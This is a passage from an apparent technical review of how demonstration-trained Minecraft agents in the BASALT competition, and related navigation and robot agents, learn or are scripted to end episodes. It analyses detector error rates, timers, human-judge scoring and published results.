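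A detector could check the pen just before the throw. If it accepted 90% of finished pens and wrongly accepted 5% of unfinished ones, the program would end only 32% of episodes, and 89% of those endings would be correct. In about 3% of episodes, the detector would reject a finished pen and the program would miss the ending. In the other 65%, the detector would correctly reject an unfinished pen, and the agent could use the remaining time to fetch another animal.

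### How a small error rate can end most episodes

A completion detector has to be right many times in a row, because the program runs it on every frame and a single false alarm ends the episode. Small chances of error add up, as they do for a policy that samples its actions. Suppose the detector wrongly reports a cave in 0.1% of the frames outside caves, and its errors are independent. Over 1,200 frames, the length of an average FindCave recording in 2022, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.999^{1200}$, or about 70%. Over the full three minutes, an agent that never reached a cave would have a 97% chance of ending the episode by mistake.

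To keep the chance of a false ending below 5% over 1,200 frames, the detector could make at most about one error per 23,000 frames. KAIROS's test set was too small to measure such a low rate. It held 10% of the team's labelled images, or about 8,200, and a detector with that error rate would probably have made no mistakes on them. Goecks and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy.

The approach to a cave is probably the riskiest moment. KAIROS had one label for looking at a cave and another for being inside one, and the two views can look alike at 64 by 64 pixels. Suppose the agent walks towards a cave for three seconds, or 60 frames, and the classifier has an independent 5% chance of mistaking each frame for the inside. There is then a 95% chance that the program throws the snowball before the agent has entered.

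A team can make false endings rarer by requiring more confidence before the program counts a frame as a cave, and by requiring several frames to agree. If errors are independent, requiring agreement works very well, because the chance that ten particular frames in a row are all wrong is $0.001^{10}$. But errors tend to come in runs. An agent stuck against a cliff may see only grey stone for a full second, and a classifier that mistakes one of those 20 frames for a cave may well mistake all of them.

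The next table compares several rules over 1,200 frames outside a cave. Both columns of false endings use an overall error rate of 0.1%, but in one of them the errors always come in runs of 20. The last column assumes that the classifier recognises a cave in 90% of the frames inside it, with each frame independent of the others.

| The program ends the episode when the classifier reports a cave in | False endings, independent errors | False endings, errors in runs of 20 | Average wait inside a cave |
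|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 70% | 6% | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 10 frames in a row | Almost 0% | 6% | 0.9 seconds |
| 30 frames in a row | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 11 seconds |
| 24 of the last 30 frames | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 1.3 seconds |

When errors come in runs, the one-frame rule causes fewer false endings, because the same number of errors falls on fewer separate occasions. Requiring ten frames to agree, however, becomes useless. Requiring thirty in a row would rule out the false endings, but the agent would then wait so long inside the cave that it might walk out again. Allowing a few frames to disagree avoids most of that delay.

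KAIROS probably used some kind of confidence threshold, because Shah and colleagues write that the agent threw the snowball whenever the classifier was "confident" that the agent was inside a cave. Neither they nor Goecks and colleagues give a threshold value or mention agreement between frames, so readers cannot work out how often the program ended an episode outside a cave.

The images that KAIROS labelled also came from human play. Human players rarely spend long pressed up against a wall, but agents do. Distribution shift can therefore affect a detector as well as a policy, and an error rate measured on human recordings may understate how often the detector fails when an agent gets stuck.

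### GoUp's detectors and scripts in 2022

GoUp had noticed that all four tasks follow the same pattern, in which the agent walks around, finds a target and then does something there. It used networks to find the targets and scripts for most of the rest. Milani and colleagues list the images that the team labelled, which came from the competition's recordings:

| Target | Labelled images | What the network had to find |
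|---|---|---|
| Caves and holes | 10,000 | Where they are in the image |
| Animals | 4,000 | Where they are, and of which kind |
| Flat ground | 10,000, half of them flat | Whether the ground is flat |
| Mountain top | 1,750, of which 250 show one | Whether the agent is on a mountain top |

These total 25,750 images, less than a third of what KAIROS had labelled. But GoUp's labels for caves and animals were more informative because they marked positions. A detector that locates and identifies each animal could in principle check whether a pen contains two cows and nothing else, which KAIROS's classifier could not do.

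When GoUp's network detected flat ground, a script checked the detection by making the agent take a few actions and comparing the images before and after. It could also level the ground by digging or placing blocks. If the place still wasn't flat, the agent looked for another.

Testing a detection in this way has an advantage over waiting for several frames to agree, because acting gives the agent a different view and shows it how the world responds. An agent that stands still sees nearly the same image 20 times a second, so the classifier is likely to repeat any mistake. A team could also test a detection before ending an episode, for example by having the agent turn around inside a suspected cave to check for rock on every side. A mistake matters more in that case because the agent can't try again after the episode ends, whereas an agent that wrongly detects flat ground loses some time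 but can make a second attempt.

For the house, GoUp wrote separate sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. The program used the screen image to identify which stage the building had reached, then ran the matching sequence. It also used a Hough transform, a standard method for finding straight lines in an image, to correct the direction the agent faced. KAIROS's repeated recording had no such corrections. A program that can recognise the stages of a building could also recognise when the last stage is complete, which would be a better reason to end than running out of instructions.

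Milani and colleagues do not explain what made GoUp's program press ESC, although the team published its code. The program's design suggests that the trigger differed by task. In MakeWaterfall, the agent could use the mountain-top detector to find a place to pour the water, but none of the listed networks detects waterfalls, so a script probably ended the episode after the agent moved to its viewpoint. In BuildVillageHouse, the program may have pressed ESC after the last stage. In the pen task, it could have pressed ESC after a final check with the animal detector or simply at the end of its script.

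GoUp's rule for ending FindCave is the hardest to guess. GoUp labelled caves and holes as objects in the image, but an agent can see a cave from 20 blocks away. The end action belongs inside the cave, so the program needed another rule to decide when the agent had entered. It might have counted steps after the agent reached the entrance, or waited until the cave filled most of the image. Milani and colleagues mention no separate label for being inside.

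### Would a timer have been enough?

The simplest rule would be a timer that ends the episode after a fixed number of steps, regardless of what the agent has done. None of the published descriptions of BASALT teams mentions one. The nearest example comes from another competition, the 2021 MineRL Diamond. In AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021*, a baseline notebook for that competition, a learned policy plays for 2,000 steps (100 seconds) by default, and then a script takes over to craft a wooden pickaxe and dig for cobblestone. This timer starts the script instead of ending the episode.

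A BASALT team could easily have added a timer, since the program that passes actions to MineRL can press ESC even if the policy cannot.

The right time is hard to choose. Suppose an agent needs between 40 and 120 seconds to make its waterfall and reach a viewpoint, with all times in that range equally likely. A timer set to 84 seconds, the length of an average recording, would end 45% of the episodes too early. A timer set to 120 seconds would not end any too early, but an agent that finished after 40 seconds would have to avoid spoiling its view for the other 80.

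Late timers suit the pen and house tasks best. Pressing ESC one step before the limit gives the agent as much time as possible and still counts as using the end action. But the agent then presses ESC whether or not the task is complete, so an agent that completes one pen in ten attempts will signal completion in all ten.

A timer that starts at a particular event is more useful. For instance, after the agent pours its water, a program can give it a fixed number of steps to walk away and turn around before ending the episode. KAIROS's waterfall script may have worked this way, since the agent walked forward after pouring, but Goecks and colleagues do not specify what made the agent stop walking.

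### Who decides that a task is finished?

Hand-written rules get an agent to use the end action, but they do not give it a general ability to recognise finished work, because the designers decide in advance what counts as finished.

For the waterfall task, KAIROS wrote a fixed sequence of steps rather than a reward function for beauty: find a mountain top, add some height, pour the water, step back and turn around. The team judged that a waterfall made this way would usually look good, so the agent never had to judge the result. These steps are much easier to write than a test for beauty, and they are enough when the outcome is predictable. The lack of a final check matters more for the animal pen, because animals are less predictable than falling water.

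In FindCave, the people who labelled the images decided which views counted as the inside of a cave, and the classifier learned from their decisions. This is still learning from human feedback, which the competition existed to promote, although the feedback covered single images and not whole attempts. The designers added only the rule that being inside a cave means the task is done. That rule is safe because the task defines success in almost the same words, but it doesn't cover the task's ban on digging down from the surface.

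Some robotics systems also separate moving from checking whether the task is done. In *Learning Mobile Manipulation*, Watkins (2022) compares KAIROS's classifier, which he helped build, with the "goal checker" in his robot navigation system. When that system misjudged whether it was done, it either stopped too early or passed the goal and kept going. A separate checker can still make both errors, but it lets a team measure and adjust the decision to stop without retraining the policy that moves the agent.

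Much of the work in this approach applies only to the tasks it was designed for. For a fifth task, such as building a bridge, KAIROS would have needed a new sequence of steps and probably new labels and another round of labelling. Obsidian, by contrast, used the same learning method for all four tasks and changed only the item actions, the inventory inputs, the length of training and a few settings.

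The organisers wanted to encourage general methods. Shah and colleagues hoped that counting all four tasks towards the final score would discourage task-specific solutions, but they did not forbid them. In 2022 the organisers again allowed any method that used only the permitted observations and actions, and offered separate prizes for interesting research. Milani and colleagues describe this as a compromise, because strict rules against hand-written solutions would have been hard to define and enforce.

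In 2022, KAIROS switched to an agent built on VPT that combined IQ-Learn with a reward learned from people's choices between videos of the agent's attempts. The team received a research prize for following the intent of the competition, although its agent did not rank near the top. In principle, people who compare whole videos can also teach an agent when to stop, since they see whether it ended at a sensible moment. Milani and colleagues do not report how this agent ended its episodes.

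## What did a missing or badly timed ending cost with the human judges?

A script could guarantee that an agent ended its episode, but the judges gave no separate points for doing so. They picked the better of two players, so a good ending helped only if it influenced that choice. Nobody appears to have compared two agents that differed only in how they ended their episodes. The published scores suggest that making a waterfall mattered far more than ending well, and that a scripted ending brought no measurable gain in FindCave.

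### How the judges compared two players

In both years, a judge watched two videos recorded in the same Minecraft world from the same starting point, then picked the player that had done the task better or called a draw. The organisers hired contractors as judges in 2021 and switched to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in 2022. The 2022 judges had to pass a quiz about Minecraft and justify each choice in at least 100 characters. In their retrospective on 2022, Milani and colleagues report that they discarded 417 poor answers and kept 3,049 from 65 judges.

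The organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that gives each player a skill estimate and an uncertainty. A win raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, and a surprising win moves both ratings further. A draw moves the two ratings closer together. Each task had its own ratings, and the organisers converted each rating $x$ into a normalised score:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

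Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings in that task. The denominator is never below 1, so tiny differences are not magnified when all the agents perform alike. A team's final result was the average of its four task scores in 2021 and their sum in 2022, which gives the same ranking.

A normalised score measures how far a player was from the average of that year's group. Shah and colleagues warn that scores from different years cannot easily be compared, because the 2021 leaderboard had no human players to raise the average. KAIROS's score of 2.81 for its waterfalls in 2021 therefore does not show that its agent outperformed the better of two human experts, who scored 2.42 in 2022.

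Milani and colleagues report that 80% of matches were draws in 2021. In 2022, the share ranged from 28% in FindCave to 44% in CreateVillageAnimalPen. They think the change of judges may explain some of the difference. When only one match in five has a winner, a small advantage from better endings is hard to detect.

### What the judges were asked about endings

Only the judges' choice of the better player counted towards the 2022 ratings, but they also answered more specific questions, which the organisers offered to help them choose. Milani and colleagues reproduce the forms in *BEDD*, and two of the four included a question about the ending.

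In MakeWaterfall, the judge had to say whether each player created a waterfall and whether the player ended the video "while looking at a player-constructed waterfall". The judge also had to say which player took the better picture.

An agent that made a waterfall but never pressed ESC could still get a "yes" to the question about looking at the waterfall. If it stood facing the waterfall until time ran out, the video ended with the waterfall in view. It would lose the "yes" only if it turned or walked away. An agent that pressed ESC with its waterfall behind it would also get a "no".

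The waterfall form still described taking the picture as throwing a snowball, although the 2022 agents had no snowballs. A judge who took this literally would never have seen anyone take a picture, and would have had to answer "Draw", the required answer if neither player had photographed its own waterfall. But the judges' answers to the picture question did distinguish between players, so most judges probably treated the last view in the video as the picture.

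The FindCave form had the most direct question about endings. Judges had to say which player was better at realising that it had found a cave, described on the form as "properly ending the minigame once it had entered a cave". An agent that walked into a cave and out again could get credit for finding the cave but lose on this question.

None of the questions for the pen and house tasks were about the ending. Judges of the pen task checked the fence, the gate, the animals and the location. Judges of the house task compared the houses' location, materials, style and appearance. An agent that finished a pen and then stood still until time ran out would lose nothing on these questions.

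Judges may not have noticed a missed ending in the house task. They spent an average of 375 seconds on each house comparison, including answering the questions, while a single video could last 12 minutes. Even if they played both videos at once, they must have skipped or sped up parts of the longest ones. The task description on the house form also omitted the time limit, so a judge could not easily tell whether a long video stopped because the agent ended it or because time ran out.

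*BEDD* prints one randomly chosen judge's comment for each of the four tasks, and none mentions how a player ended an attempt. The judge for the waterfall task preferred a player that "didn't finish the tasks but at least they seemed to know how to navigate". Four comments are too few to show how much the judges cared about endings, but this one shows that an agent could win a match without finishing the task.

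### What the 2021 scores suggest

The three prize-winning teams and the organisers' cloned baseline received these normalised scores in 2021:

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Cloned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| BuildVillageHouse | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
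| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS owed its overall win to the waterfall task. Its average over the other three tasks was slightly below zero, while obsidian and NotYourRL averaged about 0.7. The team's waterfall script poured the water and ended the episode, so KAIROS's lead of 2.60 over obsidian on that task reflects both reliably making a waterfall and ending in front of it.

Obsidian's agent, which had learned to end the episode beside its waterfall, scored only 0.64 more than the baseline in this task. Shah and colleagues put the typical uncertainty of one agent's TrueSkill rating at about 0.7, so if the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference between two agents is up to about 1.0 in normalised units. Obsidian's lead over the baseline could therefore be chance, but KAIROS's lead over obsidian is unlikely to be.

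FindCave is a better test of how much the ending mattered, because KAIROS's agent had nothing to build there. The agent had a rule for throwing the snowball inside a cave, but it scored only 0.03 more than the baseline. Obsidian's agent, which tended to end early, had the highest score of any team.

Ending well may still have helped in FindCave. KAIROS's agent may rarely have reached a cave, or its classifier may have ended some episodes outside one. Obsidian's agent may have explored better, which would have made up for some early endings. But if missed endings had been the baseline's main problem in this task, an agent with a working rule for ending would probably have done clearly better.

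A small effect could still have decided the prizes. Across the four tasks, KAIROS's scores add up to only 0.24 more than obsidian's. If a better-timed ending had raised obsidian's score by more than that on one task, with all other scores unchanged, obsidian would have won. Shah and colleagues think repeating the judging could plausibly have changed the order of the top three anyway.

Teams could not easily tell during the competition whether a rule for ending helped, because the public leaderboard had too few judgements to rank agents reliably. The final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's.

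### What the 2022 scores suggest

The 2022 leaderboard also included two human experts and an agent that acted at random:

| Task | Human expert 2 | Human expert 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Cloned baseline | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
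| BuildVillageHouse | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

The cloned baseline almost certainly had no way to press ESC, but it still scored between 0.74 and 1.37 points more than the random agent in every task. It was level with voggite, the third-placed team, in the pen task and only 0.13 points behind UniTeam in MakeWaterfall.

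The baseline probably lost little by being unable to end an episode, because it seldom completed a task. Its weak opponents seldom did either, so the judges decided many matches by which agent moved more sensibly or got further with the task.

The human experts scored far higher than every agent in all four tasks, including the two whose forms had no question about the ending. The smallest gap between an expert and the best agent was 0.73, in the waterfall task, where the form covered the final view in detail. The gap was more than two points in the pen task, where the experts' lead must have come mostly from building pens and catching animals.

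### GoUp's waterfalls and pictures

The results for GoUp's agent come closest to separating whether an agent made a waterfall from how well it photographed it. *BEDD* reports that the agent created waterfalls about as often as human players did, but did poorly on all the other questions, including those about location and picture quality. The paper points out that a simple count of waterfalls would have hidden these weaknesses.

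GoUp led the baseline by 1.44 points in this task and trailed the human experts by 0.73 and 1.21, so its agent scored well despite taking poor pictures. If GoUp made waterfalls about as often as the experts did, its gap to them is a rough upper limit on how much a poor ending lowered its score. The actual effect was probably smaller, since clumsier movement and worse locations also contributed to the gap. A badly placed waterfall can also lead to a poor picture even when the agent times the ending well.

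*BEDD* shows each player's result on the question about looking at the waterfall as a bar in a chart, without a number. Milani and colleagues do report that no agent outperformed the humans on any question. So none of GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline and the random agent beat the experts at ending with their own waterfall in view or once inside a cave.

The bars are also based on few episodes. Milani and colleagues calculated them from 394 comparisons among six players across four tasks, so each player received about 33 judgements per task on average. If the answers to a yes-or-no question are split evenly, 33 judgements give a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The benchmark has only 11 worlds per task, so those judgements probably cover at most 11 different videos of each player.

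For a more direct check, a researcher could use the public answers to find the waterfall matches in which both players made a waterfall but only one ended while looking at it, and count how often that player won. If that player won 90% of the matches that had a winner, the final view would be strongly linked to the judges' choice. But better agents may also choose better locations and move more smoothly, so this would not prove that the ending caused the wins.

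### KAIROS's own comparison

After the 2021 competition, KAIROS ran a study of four kinds of player. The "hybrid" was the team's winning agent. The "engineered" agent used the same scripts, including those for ending the episode, but explored at random. The other two were a cloned agent and the human players from the competition's recordings. Goecks and colleagues collected 268 comparisons from seven judges, who decided which player did the task best, which was fastest and which seemed more human. Judges could answer "None", which counted as a draw.

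Goecks and colleagues report these TrueSkill ratings, with uncertainties, for the two tasks in which the ending should matter most:

| Task and question | Cloned agent | Engineered agent | Hybrid agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave, best | 24.32 ± 1.27 | 24.29 ± 1.21 | 25.14 ± 1.19 | 32.90 ± 1.52 |
| MakeWaterfall, best | 15.16 ± 2.10 | 23.16 ± 1.60 | 26.53 ± 1.39 | 24.39 ± 1.62 |
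| MakeWaterfall, fastest | 14.67 ± 2.26 | 28.95 ± 1.74 | 28.88 ± 1.46 | 18.85 ± 2.02 |

These ratings are unnormalised, so they can't be compared with those on the leaderboards. With TrueSkill's default settings, and ignoring draws, a lead of about 4.2 points means a 76% chance of winning a match. The hybrid's 11.37-point lead over the clone in the waterfall task would mean a 97% chance.

The engineered agent accounts for most of that lead. It beat the clone by 8 points even though it explored at random, so the scripts made a large difference. But the scripts also chose when to build and poured the water, so the ending may account for little of that difference.

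In FindCave, the hybrid and the clone were more alike. Both had learned to move by copying people, and the hybrid added the rule for throwing the snowball and a script for escaping from water. It led by only 0.82 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.7 if the errors are independent, so the data are consistent with anything from a small disadvantage to a lead of about four points. Even a four-point lead would be less than half of the clone's 8.58-point gap to the human players.

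In the waterfall task, human players took longer than the hybrid to choose a spot and signal the end, and judges rated the hybrid 10 points higher for speed. But when the judges decided who did the task best, the hybrid led by only 2.14 points, about the size of the uncertainty. The judges seem to have noticed the extra time without holding it strongly against the players.

This study was small, with about 11 judgements for each of the six possible pairings on each of the four tasks. The web page picked videos at random, so the two players in a match could be in different worlds, one of which might have had a cave nearby. The human players did not always complete the task in their recordings, which may have lowered their ratings for quality and speed.

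### How to measure the cost of an ending

An experiment could isolate the effect of the ending by showing judges the same recording cut at different frames. Pressing ESC changes nothing earlier in the episode, so a video cut at a given frame is the same as the one the agent would have produced by ending there.

For the waterfall task, a person could make a waterfall, walk to a good viewpoint and then hand the controls to a cloned policy that cannot press ESC. The policy would play on until time ran out. One such recording provides four versions:

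| Version of the recording | Ending it represents |
|---|---|
| Cut before the player pours the water | Premature, with no waterfall |
| Cut after the pouring, before the player reaches the viewpoint | Premature, with a waterfall but a poor picture |
| Cut at the viewpoint | Correct |
| Uncut | Missed |

Each version would face the same opponents in the same worlds, and no judge would see more than one version of a recording. The difference in win rate between the correct and uncut versions would measure the effect of a missed ending. The two early cuts would show how much of the harm from ending too early comes from losing the waterfall and how much from losing the picture.

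An experiment could have half of the judges answer only the question about which player was better, and the other half fill in the full 2022 form. If the ending mattered more to the second group, the form's specific questions had drawn their attention to it.

Suppose that, excluding draws, the uncut version wins half of its matches and the correct version wins 60%. A researcher would need about 390 matches with a winner for each version to detect this difference at the 5% significance level with 80% power. If 31% of matches were draws, as in the 2022 waterfall task, the researcher would need about 560 matches per version. Testing both versions would then cost about $4,200 before fees, at the $3.75 per comparison that the organisers paid in 2022. With the 80% draw rate of 2021, the researcher would need almost 2,000 matches per version.

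The effect would be much harder to detect with real agents. If an agent completed a waterfall in only one of ten attempts, a correct ending could help it only in that tenth of its episodes. The same benefit of 10 percentage points would then average one point over all its matches. To detect it, a researcher would need about 39,000 matches with a winner for each version. The organisers collected 682 comparisons for the waterfall task in 2022, spread over 17 players.

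## What do other agents trained on demonstrations show about learning when to stop?

BASALT did not separately measure how agents ended their episodes, but researchers who train agents to navigate buildings do measure this. Their agents must take a stop action close to the goal, and the simulator records their distance from the goal throughout the episode.

### Reaching the goal and stopping there

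In the benchmark R2R-CE (Room-to-Room in Continuous Environments), an agent follows a written route description through a simulated building. It can step forward 0.25 metres, turn by 15 degrees or stop. The episode ends when the agent stops or has taken 500 actions. If $d_t$ is the distance to the goal after action $t$, and the agent stops at time $\tau$, the two measures are:

$$\text{success: } d_\tau \le 3 \text{ m} \qquad\qquad \text{oracle success: } \min_t d_t \le 3 \text{ m}$$

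Oracle success is the score the agent would get if it always stopped at the best point on its path. The gap between oracle success and actual success is the share of episodes in which the agent reached its goal but did not stop there.

Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNav*, report both measures for an agent built on a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text. The agent first learned to imitate computed reference routes rather than human key presses. It then trained on situations its own mistakes had led to. The test had 1,839 episodes in 11 buildings new to the agent. Over three training runs, oracle success averaged 62.2% and success averaged 53.3%.

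| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Stopped within 3 metres of the goal | 53.3% |
| Came within 3 metres, then stopped somewhere else | 8.5% |
| Stopped without ever coming within 3 metres | 34.0% |
| Never stopped | 4.2% |

The 8.9-point gap consists almost entirely of the episodes in the second row. It leaves out premature stops, because an agent that stops on the way to its goal fails by both measures. To include these, Karim and colleagues replaced the learned stop in one of the three trained models with a rule that stopped the agent within 1.5 metres of the goal. Success rose from 53.6% to 72.5%. Oracle success with the learned stop had been only 62.2%, so in at least 10% of episodes the agent would have reached the goal if it had not stopped first.

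A small gap can therefore be misleading. After imitation alone, the same model had an oracle success rate of 49.2% and a success rate of 43.9%, a gap of 5.3 points. The final version succeeded far more often but had a larger gap, 8.6 points. Its stricter threshold for stopping probably kept it moving for longer, so it reached more goals and also walked past more of them.

Karim and colleagues also list how often other recent systems reached the goal and how often they stopped there. StreamVLN reached the goal in 62.5% of episodes and stopped there in 52.8%, so it failed to stop at about 16% of the goals it reached. The larger version of Efficient-VLN did better, reaching the goal in 78.2% of episodes and stopping there in 73.2%, but it still failed to stop at about 6% of the goals it reached.

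### Rarity explains little of the remaining navigation errors

AlphaNav has a separate output for stopping, and every position within 2 metres of the goal is labelled "stop" in its training data. About one label in six is a "stop", compared with one frame in 1,710 for the end action in MakeWaterfall. Karim and colleagues also gave the stop labels 4.64 times as much weight in training, so that stop and non-stop labels counted equally in total. When running the agent, they subtracted $\ln 4.64$ from the output's log-odds to undo the resulting bias towards stopping. The agent stopped only if the corrected probability exceeded 90%.

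Even so, it stopped more than 5 metres from the goal in 32.4% of episodes. Changing the threshold barely helped. Success stayed between 51.6% and 53.3% for every threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, and choosing the best threshold for each building after the fact would have raised it only to 54.2%.

The underlying problem was that the model was often confident it had reached the goal when it hadn't. When it stopped, it gave an average probability of 95.5% to being within 2 metres of the goal, but it was that close only 45.4% of the time. Karim and colleagues tried training that concentrated on difficult stop decisions and gave the model more practice from positions it had reached itself. This cut the average error in the stop probabilities from 0.070 to 0.034, but the agent still stopped far from the goal in 33.3% of episodes, compared with 32.9% before.

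The rarity of stop actions may still matter when each recording has only one positive frame. *PIRLNav* (2023), an earlier navigation project that cloned 77,000 human demonstrations, gave extra weight to moments when the demonstrator's action changed. These moments include every stop, but also every switch from walking to turning, so the method does not single out the ending. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) argues more generally that automatically reweighting uneven data can improve a cloned policy, but its argument is not a test of stop actions.

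### Getting lost and forgetting the route

The navigation results give stronger support to the explanation that agents often fail to reach a state in which stopping would be right. Karim and colleagues separated route errors from stopping errors by replacing each part of the same model with correct information:

| | Learned stop | Correct stop |
|---|---|---|
| Learned route | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| Correct route | 84.6% | 99.7% |

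Correcting the route raised the success rate by 31.0 percentage points, and correcting the stop raised it by 18.9. Many of the bad stops also happened because the agent was lost. With a correct route, it failed in only 15.4% of episodes, even though it was using the same stop output that had ended about a third of its episodes far from the goal.

Distribution shift also played a part. Training on positions the agent had reached through its own mistakes raised success from 43.9% to 49.3%. The same number of extra training steps on positions along the correct routes barely changed the success rate, which was 44.0%. These figures cover the whole task, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from better stopping.

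The evidence on memory is less clear. AlphaNav receives eight earlier images along with the current one. When Karim and colleagues removed four of the earlier images, its success rate over 300 episodes fell from 62.7% to 18.0%. When they removed all eight, the agent never stopped. But the model had always trained with all eight, so it may have failed because the input was unfamiliar.

A fairer test shortened the memory during training, using a simpler version of the system. The share of stops far from the goal rose from 44.5% to 49.3%, and success fell from 39.4% to 36.1%. This suggests that memory helps, but each figure comes from a single training run.

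The navigation benchmark defines success as a distance, so it cannot be used to test the effect of a vague definition of completion. AlphaNav's stopping errors show that a cloned agent can fail to recognise the end of a task even when completion is defined exactly.

### Robot arms usually leave the decision to somebody else

Comparable error rates for robot arms are hard to find, because studies often let an experimenter or a program decide when the robot has finished. *LA4VLA* (2026) fine-tuned robot policies on demonstrations and tested them on three tasks, including pressing one of four buttons. An attempt at the button task succeeded if the robot pressed the right button at least once within 800 control steps. The robot did not have to stop afterwards or otherwise signal that it had finished.

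*Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026) describes policies trained on 237 demonstrations to control three robot arms. The researchers stopped the clock when the task first looked complete, so a robot that finished the task and then undid its work would still be counted as successful.

A robot may be able to end its own attempt even when its score doesn't depend on doing so. In *Embodied Task Agents Can Perform Fine Manipulation through Tactile In-Context Learning* (2026), the agent sees two complete expert episodes at the start and has a tool for finishing voluntarily. But automatic checks can end the episode first, and the success rate is calculated from the environment's records, not the agent's account. These three designs measure whether a robot can do a task, so their results cannot support any of the explanations for bad endings.

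*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separately measures whether a model completes a task and whether it also reports the result correctly. The study tested general-purpose models in simulated homes, where each model had to finish with a report on the state of the task. The models received instructions and camera images, but no signal that an action had worked. InternVL3.5-38B achieved the required state in 39.9% of 1,000 episodes, but achieved it and reported it correctly in only 17.4% of all episodes. Doubao-Seed-1.8 achieved the required state in 40.4% of episodes, and achieved it and reported it correctly in 37.1%.

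InternVL3.5-38B often ran out of steps without making a report, which resembles a failure to signal completion. These models followed instructions and were not cloned from demonstrations of the tasks, so the rarity of end actions in such demonstrations cannot explain their errors. Their results show that doing a task and recognising that it is done are separate abilities, even in models that can describe what they see.

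### Minecraft agents since BASALT

Later work with cloned Minecraft agents also suggested that limited memory was a problem. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) examined VPT agents fine-tuned on the waterfall, pen and house tasks, and attributed their failure to carry out long plans to their short window of observations. It based this on watching the agents and did not compare shorter and longer windows.

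The most informative recent agent is Mirror, which Ryu, Chen and colleagues tested on all four BASALT tasks (*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, 2026). Its video planner generates a short video of what should happen next, and a second network chooses the keys and mouse movements to make it happen. The researchers trained the planner on human gameplay videos, then fine-tuned it on the BASALT recordings for each task. The second network learned from the agent's own attempts, so this version of Mirror used no recorded human actions.

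Pressing ESC leaves no trace in the recorded images, so Mirror's planner could not learn it from video alone. Ryu and colleagues therefore trained the planner to predict a gray screen from the moment the player pressed the key. This also made the ending less rare, because Mirror plans 32 frames (1.6 seconds) ahead, so a correct plan made at any of the last 32 frames of a recording includes some gray. Those frames are about one in 53 of the starting points in an average waterfall recording.

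Ryu and colleagues compared Mirror with earlier agents in the 11 test worlds from 2022:

| Agent | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | Village house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, without recorded actions | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with recorded actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| VPT fine-tuned by cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam, 2022 | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS, 2022 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
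| GoUp, 2022 (scripts) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Human players | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Four other learned agents, including STEVE-1 and JARVIS-VLA, found a cave in 36% to 45% of worlds and completed none of the building tasks. All of these percentages are rough because there were only 11 worlds. Mirror's four successes with waterfalls (36%) are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 69%.

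Ryu and colleagues took the BASALT entrants' episodes from the competition's published data, so the cloned VPT agent among them is probably the organisers' own 2022 baseline. It entered a cave in three of the 11 worlds and never finished a pen or a house. It therefore had no finished task to signal in 30 of its 33 episodes in those tasks, and can have missed an ending in at most three. This is the most direct support so far for the explanation that cloned agents rarely reached the point where they should have stopped.

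MakeWaterfall is harder to interpret because success required both pouring the water and having the waterfall in view in the last frame, so a score of 0% does not show which part failed. The competition's judges found that GoUp's agent made waterfalls about as often as people did, but only four of its 11 episodes met the stricter test. Ryu and colleagues describe the agent placing the water and then freezing underwater. Most of its failures therefore probably came after the pouring, but an agent stuck underwater cannot take a good picture even if it times ESC well.

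### Did Mirror learn when to end?

We cannot tell from Mirror's scores whether it learned when to stop. In FindCave, the agent only had to enter a cave, not end the episode there. In MakeWaterfall, Ryu and colleagues treated a predicted gray screen as the agent pressing ESC, but they treated reaching the time limit the same way, so an agent that stood in front of its waterfall until time ran out would also succeed. Mirror succeeded four times, but they do not report how many of its episodes ended each way, so it chose to end an episode correctly at most four times.

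The planner appears to have sometimes predicted endings too early. Ryu and colleagues ignored any gray screen that appeared before the agent had received one second of movement input, to filter out false endings at the start. They also found that without an extra technique to keep its plans focused on the task, the planner often abandoned a goal after repeated failures and moved on to the next step. People seldom fail the same step many times in the recordings, so the planner may have continued as if the step had worked. That would be distribution shift leading to premature endings.

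Ryu and colleagues attribute Mirror's results on the waterfall task partly to its ability to remember where the waterfall is while it walks to a viewpoint. Its planner has direct access to the last eight seconds of frames, but the stored summaries of those frames can carry older information. The researchers did not test a version with less memory on this task, so the result is consistent with the memory explanation but does not confirm it.

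### Completion detectors and external checks

Sano and Itoga (2026), in *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)*, trained a Minecraft policy to predict completion as well as actions. The policy follows instructions like "do A, then B" and has to decide when A is finished. For training, they labelled the frames within a second of the first moment of success as "before", "hit" or "after", with finer labels for how far each frame is from that moment. Each completed subtask therefore has 39 labelled frames instead of one.

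While the agent plays, the program turns the predicted probabilities $p_t(y)$ of these labels into a score:

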